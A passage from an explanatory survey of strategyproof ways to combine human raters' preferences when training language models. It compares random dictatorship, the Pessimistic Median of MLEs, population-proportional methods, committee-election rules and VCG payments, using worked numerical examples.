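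In the earlier example with questions about drugs and diet, the impact vector needs only two entries, one for bluntness on each topic. With the topics treated separately, each entry runs from −1/2 (always gentle) to 1/2 (always blunt), so a model that is always blunt has the vector (1/2, 1/2). The fifth rater values blunt drug answers at −2 and blunt diet answers at 1, so their welfare is −2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = −1/2, as found earlier.

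Wojtowicz and colleagues use this description to find strategyproof rules. A rule is strategyproof if and only if everyone else's reports determine which impacts a rater can choose from, and the rule gives that rater their favourite of these. Nobody knows a simple description of all such rules, but one large group is easy to use. The developer treats each question as a separate vote, counts only which answer each rater prefers, and makes sure that an extra vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it. If everyone agrees, the model must do what they want.

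Exaggeration can't help under these rules because they ignore how strongly a person prefers an answer. Misstating which answer is better can't help either, since the vote affects only that question. Voting on each question separately avoids the problem with outputs A, B and C in the previous section, where one winner had to settle all three comparisons at once.

The developer can also use a different voting rule for each question, as long as they choose it before seeing the reports. They could use a majority vote on requests for dangerous instructions, so that the model never complies just because a few raters want it to. On matters of taste, they could make the chance of each answer proportional to its votes.

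Using proportional chances for every question gives exactly the same welfare as random dictatorship. It is strategyproof for any set of weights fixed beforehand, so a known minority can count for more than its numbers. In the drug and diet example, suppose that the first four raters also have a very slight preference for blunt diet answers, too weak to affect the totals:

| Rule | Drug answers that are blunt | Each majority rater | Fifth rater | Total |
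|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 100% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| Random dictatorship, equal weights | 80% | 0.30 | −0.10 | 1.10 |
| Random dictatorship, fifth rater counts double | 67% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

With equal weights, the fifth rater is still slightly worse off than under a coin flip. Doubling their weight makes them better off, and they can't improve on that by lying. Raters don't need to know the weights to be sure honesty is best. But the weights must not depend on anyone's answers, and if they depend on group membership, the developer has to check that membership.

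A single model can replace the lottery because every mixture of two possible impacts is also possible, and each impact inside the set of possible impacts matches exactly one choice of values for the model to act on. The developer calculates the lottery's average impact and then finds the values that produce it. The resulting model may not answer every question in the same proportions as the lottery, but it gives each rater the same total welfare as the lottery does on average.

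Impacts at the edge of the set are an exception. In the example, all five raters want blunt diet answers, so the lottery would give blunt answers every time. A model that always leaves some chance of the other answer can get as close to this as the developer likes but can't reach it.

### What random dictatorship costs

Random dictatorship ignores the strength of preferences, so it can do badly when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. Suppose nine raters prefer a blunt answer with a strength of 1, while the tenth prefers a gentle answer with a strength of 100 because a blunt one would hurt them badly. Always answering gently would give a total welfare of 45.5, and flipping a coin would give 0. Random dictatorship answers bluntly 90% of the time, for a total of −36.4.

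Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever weights the developer fixes in advance, this loss can leave random dictatorship with an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare under some set of preferences. Extra weight for a known minority helps only if the developer correctly guesses who will have the most at stake.

They also prove that the loss is small when people's preferences are similar, and measured it in four sets of real choices. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved in a food donation programme chose which organisation should get a delivery. The third used trolley problems from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The fourth, Community Alignment, is also the source of the 2,387 people in the earlier test of welfare floors.

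| Data | Average lead of the majority, in percentage points | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 41 | 41.8% |

A lead of 60 points means people split 80 to 20. The loss is measured against the highest average welfare any model could achieve, and it grows as the majority's lead shrinks. The extreme losses in the theorem didn't occur, because these datasets don't contain small groups with overwhelming stakes.

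These figures depend on preferences that the researchers estimated from each person's choices. The estimates correctly predicted 88% of held-out choices for kidney allocation but only 60% for the Moral Machine, so some of the disagreement in the Moral Machine data may be estimation error. The people in the data also had no reason to lie, so this tests what is lost by using the rule, not whether the rule makes people honest.

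Fixed weights also don't guarantee that everyone benefits. Under random dictatorship, some people in Community Alignment did worse than under a coin flip, as did some under average welfare and ordinary RLHF. When people's choices were highly consistent, welfare varied less from person to person under random dictatorship than under the other two rules.

### When ordinary RLHF is already a lottery

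Standard RLHF can have the same effects on welfare as random dictatorship, which copies a randomly picked rater on each question, even though no one designed it to. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive this from how developers fit the reward model, which makes its predictions match the raters' actual choices, on average, for every feature. The result holds if the model chooses with those predicted probabilities and users' questions resemble the ones in training.

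If raters always pick the answer they prefer, this is one of the strategyproof voting rules above. If the same mix of raters also judges every kind of question, it is random dictatorship. Someone who supplies 5% of the comparisons then has 5% of the weight, so developers already set the weights when they decide whom to recruit and how much work to give them. They could increase a minority's influence by asking its members to judge more comparisons. Less consistent raters still have a reason to exaggerate, as shown earlier, but the possible gain shrinks quickly as they become more consistent.

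This is consistent with the earlier Borda example, where a decisive supporter of X gained by falsely claiming to prefer Y and Z to W. The developer there trained the model to produce only the top-scoring output, whereas the lottery result assumes that the model chooses with the fitted probabilities. The win counts show what difference that makes:

| Output | Wins, everyone honest | Wins after the lie |
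|---|---|---|
| W | 13 | 11 |
| X | 12 | 12 |
| Y | 5 | 6 |
| Z | 0 | 1 |

If the model chooses between the same pairs using the fitted probabilities, each output gets the same number of wins that the raters gave it. X is chosen exactly as often as before, but W is chosen less often and Y and Z more often. The liar likes both Y and Z less than W, so the lie now hurts the person who told it.

RLHF usually falls between these two cases. Suppose 60% of decisive raters prefer output A to output B, and the original model was equally likely to produce either. The fitted scores then differ by about 0.41. The parameter β sets how strongly training favours reward. If β is 1, the policy produces A 60% of the time and the minority gets its 40% share. If β is 10, A's share rises to 98% and the minority's falls to 2%.

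## What does strategyproofness cost when rewards are learned from comparisons?

Random dictatorship lost between 16% and 42% of the best attainable welfare in the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined. Another strategyproof rule might lose less, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that when the developer must infer raters' preferences from comparisons, any strategyproof training method loses nearly all the attainable welfare in the worst case. They also propose a method that loses little under stronger assumptions, but those assumptions tend to fail when a minority has a lot at stake.

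### The setting

There are k raters. Each output has d features, such as detail and warmth, and the developer knows how much of each feature an output contains. Each rater's reward for an output is a sum over its features, as in the paper's two-output examples, and θᵢ lists the values that rater i places on the features. A cap B on the overall size of θᵢ limits how strong any rater's preferences can be.

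Each rater judges n pairs of outputs that the developer has picked in advance, choosing one output from each pair according to the Bradley-Terry formula. A misreporting rater answers every comparison as if θᵢ were different, so the definition excludes raters who change individual answers afterwards. Under the formula, chance sometimes leads honest raters to pick the output they like less, and the researchers did not want to treat correcting such a slip as manipulation.

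A method's approximation ratio is the average welfare it achieves divided by the highest average that any policy could achieve.

### Turning an election into a training run

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for every strategyproof method with k raters, there are preferences for which it achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible welfare. With 100 raters, that is about 1%. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the bound holds even if the method learns every rater's reported preferences perfectly.

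The proof turns any election into a training problem with one prompt. Each candidate becomes an output with a feature that no other output has, so raters can rank the outputs in any order. Each voter becomes a rater who values their first choice at 1, their second at slightly less, say 0.99, and all the others at close to 0. The output that the trained model produces wins the election. If no rater can gain by lying to the training method, no voter can gain by lying in the election. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a training method that doesn't use chance must then either always follow one particular rater or only choose between two particular outputs.

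Suppose there are five raters and the method always follows rater 1:

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Each of raters 2–5 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.998 |

The method picks A, which achieves about a fifth of the welfare B would. A method limited to two outputs can do even worse, because if all five raters like two other outputs best, everyone gets almost nothing.

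Using chance doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a random mixture of rules that follow one person and rules that choose between two fixed options. To show that such mixtures can do badly, the proof uses an example in which each rater has a different favourite, worth 1, and all share the same second choice, worth 0.99. Following any one rater satisfies only that rater, so with five raters the average is about 0.2, while the shared second choice would give everyone 0.99. Rules that choose between two fixed options can't reliably find that second choice, because in a long list of outputs at least one has very little chance of being picked, and the proof can use that output as the second choice.

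If every rater would lose little by accepting the same second choice, a developer who knew this would pick it. But a rater who wants their favourite can claim that the second choice is worth nothing to them, so a method that relies on such claims rewards lying.

### Why this is a worst case

By the theorem, each strategyproof method fails for some preferences, but those preferences may be rare. Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the result to "the worst case" in the abstract of the published paper.

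When rewards are never negative, random dictatorship achieves at least 1/k of the best possible average welfare, so the bound can't be any worse than that. Each rater has a 1/k chance of having their favourite chosen, so they expect at least 1/k of the most they could get.

This doesn't contradict the finding by Wojtowicz and colleagues that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best welfare, because they measure welfare relative to a coin flip. In the earlier example of nine raters against one, random dictatorship scored −36.4 on that measure, while always answering gently scored 45.5. If we instead set zero at each rater's worst outcome, the totals are 18.1 and 100, so random dictatorship achieves 18% of the best welfare, above the 1/k floor of 10%.

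Losses on real preferences have been much smaller than the theorem's worst case. The food donation data came from 19 people, so a bound of 1/k permits a loss of almost 95%, but random dictatorship lost 31%. The comparison is loose because the two losses are measured from different zero points. Still, raters in that data often agreed, whereas the proof relies on raters whose favourites have nothing in common.

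A developer can also rule out the worst case by limiting the kinds of decision the method makes. The proof needs at least three outputs that raters may rank in any order. A method that takes the median on a single scale or holds separate votes on each question doesn't have to handle such rankings. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe their result that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof as complementary to this work. Their result covers raters whose choices are never random and who can therefore lie only about which answer they prefer, while the raters here can also change how consistently they choose.

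### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose applies the median to each feature separately. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the list of values that makes a rater's actual choices most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Compute an MLE for each rater, using only that rater's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, build a confidence set containing all the values that the rater could plausibly hold. The set is narrow for features that the comparisons tested well and wide for features they hardly tested.
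3. Pick one plausible list of values for each rater and take the median of each feature separately. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks, which gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest welfare it would have under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose three raters have the plausible values below. The model can set each feature anywhere from −1 (as little as possible) to 1 (as much as possible).

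| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.6 to −0.2 |
| Rater 2 | −0.3 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Rater 3 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 |
| **Plausible medians** | **0.1 to 0.5** | **−0.1 to 0.3** |

The median for detail is positive whichever plausible values are correct, so the model gives as much detail as it can. The median for warmth could be positive or negative. Full warmth might have a welfare of −0.1, and no warmth might have a welfare of −0.3, so the cautious choice is to leave warmth at 0. (The real confidence sets link the features together, which this example ignores.)

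With unlimited data, each confidence set shrinks to a single point and honesty is always the best strategy. The model then sets each feature to its maximum if the median for that feature is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative, so only the median's sign matters. A rater can't improve that sign by misreporting, for the same reason that lying doesn't help when a group chooses the median of reports on a single scale.

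With limited data, exaggeration can still help a little. Suppose a rater truly values warmth at 0.1, but the data only narrow the value to between −0.1 and 0.3. If that rater is in the middle of the group, the model leaves warmth at 0. By answering as if the value were 0.5, the rater moves the range to between 0.3 and 0.7, and the model switches to full warmth. The rater gains only 0.1, because they value warmth so little. Someone who valued it at 3 would gain more from full warmth, but their honest answers would already put the whole range above zero, so they would have no need to exaggerate.

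### What the two guarantees promise

The first guarantee limits what a rater can gain by lying. With probability at least 1 − δ, rater i's gain is at most

c × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here c is a constant, d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κᵢ measures how well those comparisons cover the features. If each rater judges four times as many comparisons, the limit roughly halves. The number of raters has little effect on the limit because it appears only inside a logarithm.

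A smaller κᵢ means better coverage. Suppose the two outputs in every pair differ by 1 in warmth and the comparisons test warmth separately from other features. A policy with 1 unit of warmth then adds a term of size 1 to the coverage measure. If only one pair in 100 differs in warmth, the term is 10, and the developer needs 100 times as many comparisons to offset it. Raters can't change κᵢ by lying, because it depends on the pairs and not on the answers.

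Ordinary guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset only require the data to cover the best policy well. The strategyproofness guarantee requires good coverage of every policy the model could adopt, because a lie might lead to a policy that honest training would never produce. If the developer only needs honesty to be nearly the best strategy when everyone else is honest, the data only has to cover the policy that results from honest reports.

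The limit is useful only when n is large compared with d. If a reward model uses 4,000 features and each rater judges 100 pairs, √(d/n) is about 6.3, even before multiplying by the other factors. The constant also grows quickly with the maximum size of the rewards. It is about 5 when the maximum is 1 and about 150 when the maximum is 5, so keeping the same guarantee at the higher maximum takes almost 900 times as many comparisons.

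The limit on how much a rater can gain therefore loosens as raters become more decisive, whereas the incentive to exaggerate in ordinary RLHF disappears when raters are perfectly consistent. A rater who always picks the warmer output reveals the direction of their preference but not its strength, which makes the full list of values hard to estimate. Because this method depends mostly on the direction, the limit may overstate how much decisive raters can gain.

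The second guarantee limits the loss of average welfare compared with the best policy:

c × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + c × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × κ*

Here κ* measures coverage of the best policy in the data from the rater whose data covers it worst. The first term accounts for the difference between the median and the average of the raters' values, and the second accounts for errors in estimating those values.

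Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. Going from 10 raters to 100 cuts the first term to about a third, ignoring the logarithm. The second would otherwise grow tenfold, and holding it constant requires each rater to judge 100 times as many pairs, or 1,000 times as many across all raters. This suits a small panel whose members each judge many pairs better than a large user base in which each person judges only a few.

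The factor of k comes from adding up the possible effect of every rater's error on the median. But on any single feature, the median can't move further than the largest of those errors, so a tighter proof might reduce this factor. No proof can remove the √(d/n) part, because no RLHF method can do better than that in the worst case, even with honest raters. The same two guarantees hold, with a suitable measure of coverage, when the model makes a sequence of decisions instead of giving one answer.

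### When features can't move independently

Both guarantees assume that the policies available to the model form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. With two features, such as detail and warmth, the model can combine any possible level of one with any possible level of the other. This independence lets the developer settle each feature by a separate vote.

The assumption fails in the election used to prove the 1/k bound, because each output has its own feature and the model can produce more of one output only by producing less of another. The theorem and the method can therefore both be correct.

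Real models have to make similar trade-offs. An answer can't be as short as possible and also include every caveat, and a limit on length makes many features compete for space. Suppose raters have compared answers with various amounts of summary and warning, but the deployed model has room for only one of the two:

| | Value of a summary | Value of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
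| Rater 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Rater 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With honest reports, the model gives a warning. If rater 1 claims to value a summary at 1, the summary's median rises to 0.9 and the model gives a summary instead. Rater 1's reward increases from 0.2 to 0.5, while average welfare falls from 0.53 to 0.50.

Here the developer can restore honesty by treating the choice as one feature, the value of a summary minus the value of a warning. The raters' values for this feature are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.7. The median is 0.3, so the model gives a summary, and no rater can gain by lying. This doesn't work for three competing outputs, because no choice of features makes the set of possible mixtures a box.

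The usual penalty for drifting far from the original model causes a different problem. It makes the size of the median matter as well as its sign, since a larger median justifies a larger change. Suppose three raters value warmth at −0.5, 0.2 and 1, and the middle rater wants as much warmth as possible and doesn't care about drift. By reporting 5, they raise the median from 0.2 to 1, which makes the model warmer. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted sets of policies, and rewards that aren't simple sums of features, to future work.

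### What the median does to minorities

Even when the box assumption holds, the method can work against a minority that cares strongly. Suppose three raters value a feature at −1 and two value it at +5. The average is 1.4, but the median is −1, so the method sets the feature to its minimum. The table compares the method with other rules when everyone reports honestly.

| Rule | Level of the feature | Each majority rater | Each minority rater | Average |
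|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 1 | −1 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | −0.2 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.28 |
| Pessimistic Median | −1 | 1 | −5 | −1.4 |

The Pessimistic Median gives the minority the worst possible result and makes average welfare as low as it can be. The two minority raters can't improve their result by falsely reporting +50, which is the purpose of using a median. But the median prevents this by leaving out how strongly raters care, so true reports of strong preferences have no effect either. Random dictatorship is also strategyproof, and it treats this minority better because each of the five raters still has some influence on the result.

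A minority can lose even if nobody opposes it. Suppose one rater in five needs answers formatted for a screen reader and values this at 5, while the other four don't notice the formatting. The median is 0, and small estimation errors make it unclear whether the true median is positive or negative, so the method leaves the formatting at a neutral level. Formatting every answer for screen readers would help one rater without hurting the others. The same happens if 49 raters in 100 need it. Leaving indifferent raters out of the median would fix this case, and with unlimited data honesty would still be the best strategy, as it is in a majority vote with abstentions.

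These cases also limit the second guarantee, which relies on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, treats raters as random draws from a population and assumes only that their values are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are at least as rare as they would be under some bell curve. This assumption doesn't ensure that the median approaches the average. If 60% of a population values a feature at 0 and 40% values it at 1, the average is 0.4 and the median is 0. Adding raters doesn't close this gap, since the median is 0 in about 68% of random panels of five and in about 98% of panels of 101.

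The proof wrongly assumes that fewer than half of the population can be any given distance to one side of the average. In this example, 60% of people are 0.4 below it. The median does approach the average if the population's median and average are equal, as they are when values are spread symmetrically. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention coverage in the published abstract as the condition for reaching the best policy, but good coverage can't close the gap between the median and the average, because coverage concerns what the comparisons test, not what people value.

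Preferences can be symmetric even when some minorities feel strongly. If 20% of people value a feature at −5, 20% value it at 5 and the rest don't care, the median and the average are both 0. But symmetry rules out a minority whose strong preference has no equally strong opposition, and such minorities are often the ones that need protection.

The same problem affects a claim by Kleine Buening and colleagues about exaggeration. They argue that average welfare can't suffer if raters exaggerate in the direction of their true preferences, because exaggeration only keeps estimation errors from hiding those preferences. That is right if the median and the average have the same sign. But suppose three raters value a feature at 0.1 and two value it at −5. If everyone is honest and the estimates are imprecise, the method leaves the feature at 0. If the three exaggerate enough to make their preference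 clear, the method raises the feature to its maximum, and average welfare falls from 0 to −1.94.

A developer who knows in advance which raters need protection can give them more weight in each median. As with a single number, honesty remains the best strategy as long as the weights don't depend on anyone's answers, apart from the small gains that estimation error allows. In the first example, doubling the weight of each of the two minority raters gives them 4 of the 7 units of weight, which moves the feature from its minimum to its maximum. With a weight of 1.4 each, they would have 2.8 units against the majority's 3, and the feature would stay at its minimum.

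## Can proportional representation itself limit manipulation?

In the last example, a modest change in the minority's weight moved the feature from its minimum to its maximum. Under rules that jump like this, anyone who can push the weight past the threshold gains a lot. Kim and colleagues propose a training method without such jumps. It keeps each group's share of the model's outputs roughly proportional to the group's size, which also limits how much a group can gain by lying.

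### Why near-ties reward lying

In the near-tie described earlier, RLHF without a drift penalty switches from never producing an output to always producing it when support for that output rises from 49% to 51%.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative designed for cases where majority preferences form a cycle, has the same problem. It treats training as a game between two policies, won by the one whose output raters prefer. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If one output beats every other head to head, that policy always produces it, however narrow the majorities are.

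Raters can't exploit the jump by lying when there are only two outputs, but they can when there are three, and Kim and colleagues give an example for each method. In the RLHF example, 30% of raters rank the outputs A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A has the highest Borda score, so the model always produces A. If the 45% who prefer B falsely rank A last, the model always produces B.

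In the Nash learning example, three groups of raters each have a different favourite output and are evenly split over the other two. Say 34.3% favour A, 32.3% favour B and 33.3% favour C. A narrowly beats both rivals, so the model always produces A. C's supporters then all claim to prefer B to A, which creates a cycle. B now beats A by 66 to 34, while A beats C and C beats B by only 50.5 to 49.5. In a three-way cycle, Nash learning gives each output a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. C therefore goes from never appearing to appearing 94% of the time, although only a third of raters favour it.

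### A cap on what a group can take

Kim and colleagues set two requirements. One, population-proportional alignment, is the floor described earlier. It requires each output's probability to be at least some fraction α of the share of raters who like that output best. A group here means everyone with the same favourite, so the developer doesn't have to sort raters by background.

Population-bounded manipulability adds a ceiling. If a group with a share w of the raters changes its reports in any way, and everyone else's reports stay the same, the probability of the group's favourite must be no more than

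γ₁w + γ₂

where γ₁ is above zero and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. With γ₁ = 1, a group can never get more than its share. With γ₁ = 1/2, a group of 45% can get at most 72.5%. Whatever value the developer picks for γ₁, only a group containing all the raters can get its favourite every time. RLHF and Nash learning fail every version of this requirement.

The cap limits how far a whole group can end up over-represented, while strategyproofness means that no single rater can gain at all by lying. A rule can satisfy one without the other. Majority voting between two outputs is strategyproof but breaks the cap, because a group of 51% gets everything without lying. A rule that respects the cap can still reward lies, for instance by letting a group of 30% raise its favourite from 10% to 30%.

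### Estimating shares from comparisons

Random dictatorship meets both requirements in their strictest form, but it requires each rater's favourite, which pooled comparisons may not reveal. Suppose three equal groups rank the outputs A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds A to C, and two-thirds B to C. The totals would be the same if two-thirds of the raters ranked the outputs A, B, C and the rest ranked them C, B, A. Random dictatorship would produce each output a third of the time in the first population, but would never produce B in the second.

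This doesn't contradict the finding by Wojtowicz and colleagues that ordinary RLHF can match random dictatorship. Their model chooses between two answers at a time, so it only needs the support for each answer against the other. Here the model must choose one output from a longer list. A developer could also work out raters' favourites directly by recording who made each comparison and asking each rater for enough comparisons.

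With pooled data, Kim and colleagues use an upper limit on each group's size. Everyone whose favourite is A picks A over every rival, so A's supporters can't be more numerous than the raters who pick it in its worst contest. The method calls this lowest level of support u and makes each output's probability proportional to it:

probability of an output = its u / the sum of u over all outputs

With two outputs, u is exactly each group's share, so a shift from 49% to 51% moves the policy by two percentage points.

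With more outputs, the u values can add up to more than 1. Each group is then guaranteed at least its proportional share divided by that sum. The developer can calculate the guaranteed fraction of the share from the comparisons. In a simulation with 20 outputs and 1,000 varied rankings, it averaged 0.34. No method that relies on pooled comparisons can guarantee much for every population. If every pair of outputs splits the raters evenly, the data give no reason to favour any output, yet one output could be the favourite of half the raters and the last choice of the other half. With 20 outputs, choosing each equally often would give the first half its favourite only 5% of the time, a tenth of its 50% share.

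### A lie that restores proportionality

Suppose 50% of raters rank the outputs A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, A, C, and the other 20% rank them C, B, A. Half the raters prefer A to B, and the other half prefer B to A, so both have a u of 0.5. C has a u of 0.2. The largest group can do better by claiming to like B least:

| Output | Share who like it best | u, honest | Probability, honest | u after the lie | Probability after the lie |
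|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 20% | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The lie cuts B's support against C from 80% to 30%, which becomes B's new u. A's probability rises by about 8 percentage points.

The misreporting also makes the result exactly proportional, which it was not under honest reporting. Raters who like C best prefer B to A, and the method can't distinguish their votes from those of B's own supporters, so it had given B too much.

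The group can't gain any more than this. It already picks A in every comparison, so it can't raise A's u. Nor can it push a rival's u below the rival's true share, because the rival's own supporters still vote for it every time. The rivals' u values therefore add up to at least 1 − w, and the favourite's probability is at most

u / (u + 1 − w)

Here this limit is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, exactly the value reached by lying. Kim and colleagues prove that the limit never exceeds (w + 1)/2, the cap with γ₁ = 1/2.

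The same limit makes the two earlier lies much less profitable:

| Lying group | Method | Favourite's probability, honest | After the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% who favour B | RLHF | 0% | 100% |
| 45% who favour B | Proportional method | 36% | 45% |
| 33% who favour C | Nash learning | 0% | 94% |
| 33% who favour C | Proportional method | 33% | 37% |

### Where the cap is weak

Not every lie brings the result closer to proportionality. Suppose 40% of raters rank the outputs A, B, C and 30% rank them B, A, C. The other 30% like C best, and half of them prefer A to B. Honest reports give A a probability of 0.42 and B 0.35. If A's supporters put B last, A rises to 0.48, above its supporters' 40% share, and B falls to 0.26, below its supporters' 30% share. A group can therefore use this lie to take influence from a smaller one.

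The general cap, (w + 1)/2, is also loose for small groups. For a group of 10%, it is 55%, but the more exact limit is usually much lower. If that group's favourite has a u of 0.2, lying can't get it chosen more than 18% of the time. If neither u nor w is above one half, a group can't get its favourite chosen more than half the time.

Both limits describe what a group could do if all its members lied together. In the first example, a lone liar would gain nothing. With 1,000 raters, 800 prefer B to C and 500 prefer B to A, so B's u stays at 0.5 until more than 300 of A's 500 supporters have put B last. An individual can gain if their vote affects a rival's worst contest, but one vote in 1,000 changes any u by at most 0.001, so the main risk is an organised campaign.

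Whether the lie benefits raters also depends on how much they like their second choice. Kim and colleagues count a group's utility only as the probability of its favourite. If A's supporters value A at 1 and C at 0, the lie in the first example no longer benefits them once they value B at more than about 0.71, because it makes the model produce B less often and C more often. The analysis also covers only one group's false rankings at a time. It still applies when every group lies in its own interest, with u calculated from the false reports, but it doesn't cover two groups that lie to help each other.

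### The test on film rankings

Kim and colleagues tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, from the MovieLens collection of film ratings. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons at random and trained a policy to recommend films. They then let one group at a time rearrange its rankings to make the policy recommend the group's favourite film as often as possible, and averaged the gains over all the groups.

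| Method | Average gain in the favourite's probability |
|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.0552 |
| Nash learning | 0.0166 |
| Proportional method, β = 1 | 0.0009 |

RLHF always recommends a single film, so its average gain implies that about one group in 18 could move its favourite from never recommended to always recommended by misreporting. Under the proportional method, the average gain was less than a tenth of a percentage point.

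The parameter β controls how strongly the method favours outputs with broad support. It is different from the β that governs the strength of reward in RLHF. The method multiplies each output's u by exp(βu) before computing the probabilities, so β = 0 changes nothing. If two outputs split the raters 60 to 40, the more popular one appears 65% of the time at β = 1 and 92% at β = 10. As β grows without limit, the policy approaches always picking the output with the highest u, which is the one that beats every other output head to head, if there is one.

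A higher β makes the policy more popular but less proportional. Kim and colleagues measured popularity by win rate, or how often raters would prefer the policy's film to one picked at random. As β increased, the win rate rose from 0.599 to 0.778, matching RLHF at the highest β, while the worst-served group went from getting 49% of its proportional share to getting nothing. For β up to 10, the proportional method was generally less open to manipulation than the two methods it was compared with.

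Any proportional policy must lose some popularity. With a 60 to 40 split between two outputs, always producing the majority's favourite has a win rate of 55% against a random choice, while producing each output in exact proportion to its support has a win rate of 51%. At low β, the proportional method does better than choosing films at random, but it gives up much of the popularity that RLHF achieves.

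Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on simulated preferences. In one test, 80% of the raters wanted answers that a young schoolchild could follow and 20% wanted answers that only a specialist could. These tests measured win rate and proportionality but not manipulation. A language model has too many possible outputs to compare them all, so the method trains a second predictor to estimate which rival each output does worst against. The theorem leaves out this step, and its proof assumes the levels of support are known exactly, so it doesn't show how false reports could affect those estimates.

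### Why committee elections give the opposite impression

In simulations of committee elections, proportional rules were manipulable more often than approval voting. For *Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules and Strategic Voting* (2018), Lackner and Skowron generated 1,000 random elections in which 24 voters filled four seats from eight candidates. They counted the elections in which at least one voter could gain by lying, first with every voter approving two candidates and then with every voter approving three.

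| Rule | Manipulable, two approvals | Manipulable, three approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 0% | 0% |
| Phragmén's rule | 66% | 85% |
| Proportional Approval Voting | 71% | 81% |
| Monroe's rule | 92% | 100% |
| Chamberlin-Courant | 95% | 100% |

Under Phragmén's rule, voters build up equal budgets and pool them to buy seats for candidates they approve. Monroe's rule assigns an equal number of voters to each winner and maximises the number who approve the winner assigned to them.

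The rules differ in many ways, so Lackner and Skowron also tested a family of rules that vary only in how much less each additional approved winner counts for a voter. Approval voting is at one end of the family and counts every approved winner equally. Rules near the other end give almost no weight to any approved winner after a voter's first. Manipulable elections became more common towards that end, which is consistent with Peters's theorem.

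These results and the MovieLens results can both be right because they compare proportional rules with different alternatives. Approval voting is strategyproof here, so any proportional rule can only be more manipulable. RLHF and Nash learning are winner-take-all methods that can reward lies heavily, so a proportional method has plenty of room to improve on them.

The measurements differ too. Lackner and Skowron count an election as manipulable if one voter in 24 could gain anything, even slightly better odds when a random draw breaks a tie between committees. The film test averages the size of the gain over whole groups, so a method could be manipulable in every election and still score well if each gain were tiny.

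*Strategic Voting under Incomplete Information in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Tsiaxiras, 2021) counts both the elections that someone could manipulate and the voters who could do so. Under Proportional Approval Voting, when free riding was possible, it tended to be possible for many voters in the same election. It was possible in about twice as many elections as other kinds of lie, but for about ten times as many voters.

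The most important difference is that committee seats are indivisible. Tsiaxiras gives an example in which 20 voters fill two seats under Proportional Approval Voting. Ten voters approve a and b, and the other ten approve a and c, so a is sure of a seat and b and c tie for the other. If one of b's supporters hides their approval of a, b wins the second seat outright, and c's chance falls from 50% to zero. The rule is proportional overall, but its last seat is still winner-take-all, so a small change in reports near a tie can cause a large change in the outcome, as in RLHF.

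Indivisible seats also make free riding low-risk. The voter who hides their approval of a loses nothing, because a's seat is safe. When a policy divides its time among outputs, even a popular output can lose some of its share. When A's supporters put B last in the first example, the model produced B 30% of the time instead of 42%, so the lie hurt anyone in the group who also liked B.

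## Can payments or limited vote budgets make strong claims credible?

Most rules that make honesty the best strategy ignore how strongly raters care, because anyone can claim to care a great deal. Strong claims would be easier to believe if raters had to give something up to make them, such as money or influence over other questions.

### Charging raters for the harm they cause

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, picks the option with the highest total reported value. It then charges each participant the loss that their report causes everyone else. A participant whose report doesn't change the result pays nothing.

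The mechanism also works when some participants have a fixed extra weight. Suppose two raters prefer A, a third prefers B, and the developer decided beforehand to count the third rater double. All values are measured in money.

| | Preference | Weight | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A by 1 | 1 | 1 for A |
| Rater 2 | A by 1 | 1 | 1 for A |
| Rater 3 | B by 1.5 | 2 | 3 for B |

B wins by 3 to 2. Without rater 3, A would have won, so rater 3's report causes the other two raters a total loss of 2. The mechanism divides this loss by rater 3's weight and charges rater 3 the result, which is 1. Rater 3 is still 0.5 better off than under A.

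Rater 3 can't change this price, because it depends only on the other reports and the fixed weight. It equals the smallest claim that would have made B win. If rater 3 valued B at only 0.8, an honest report would lose, 1.6 to 2. Claiming 1.5 would still win, but rater 3 would then pay 1 for something worth 0.8.

The extra weight works as a discount. At a weight of 1, rater 3 would have to pay 2 to get B, more than B is worth to them.

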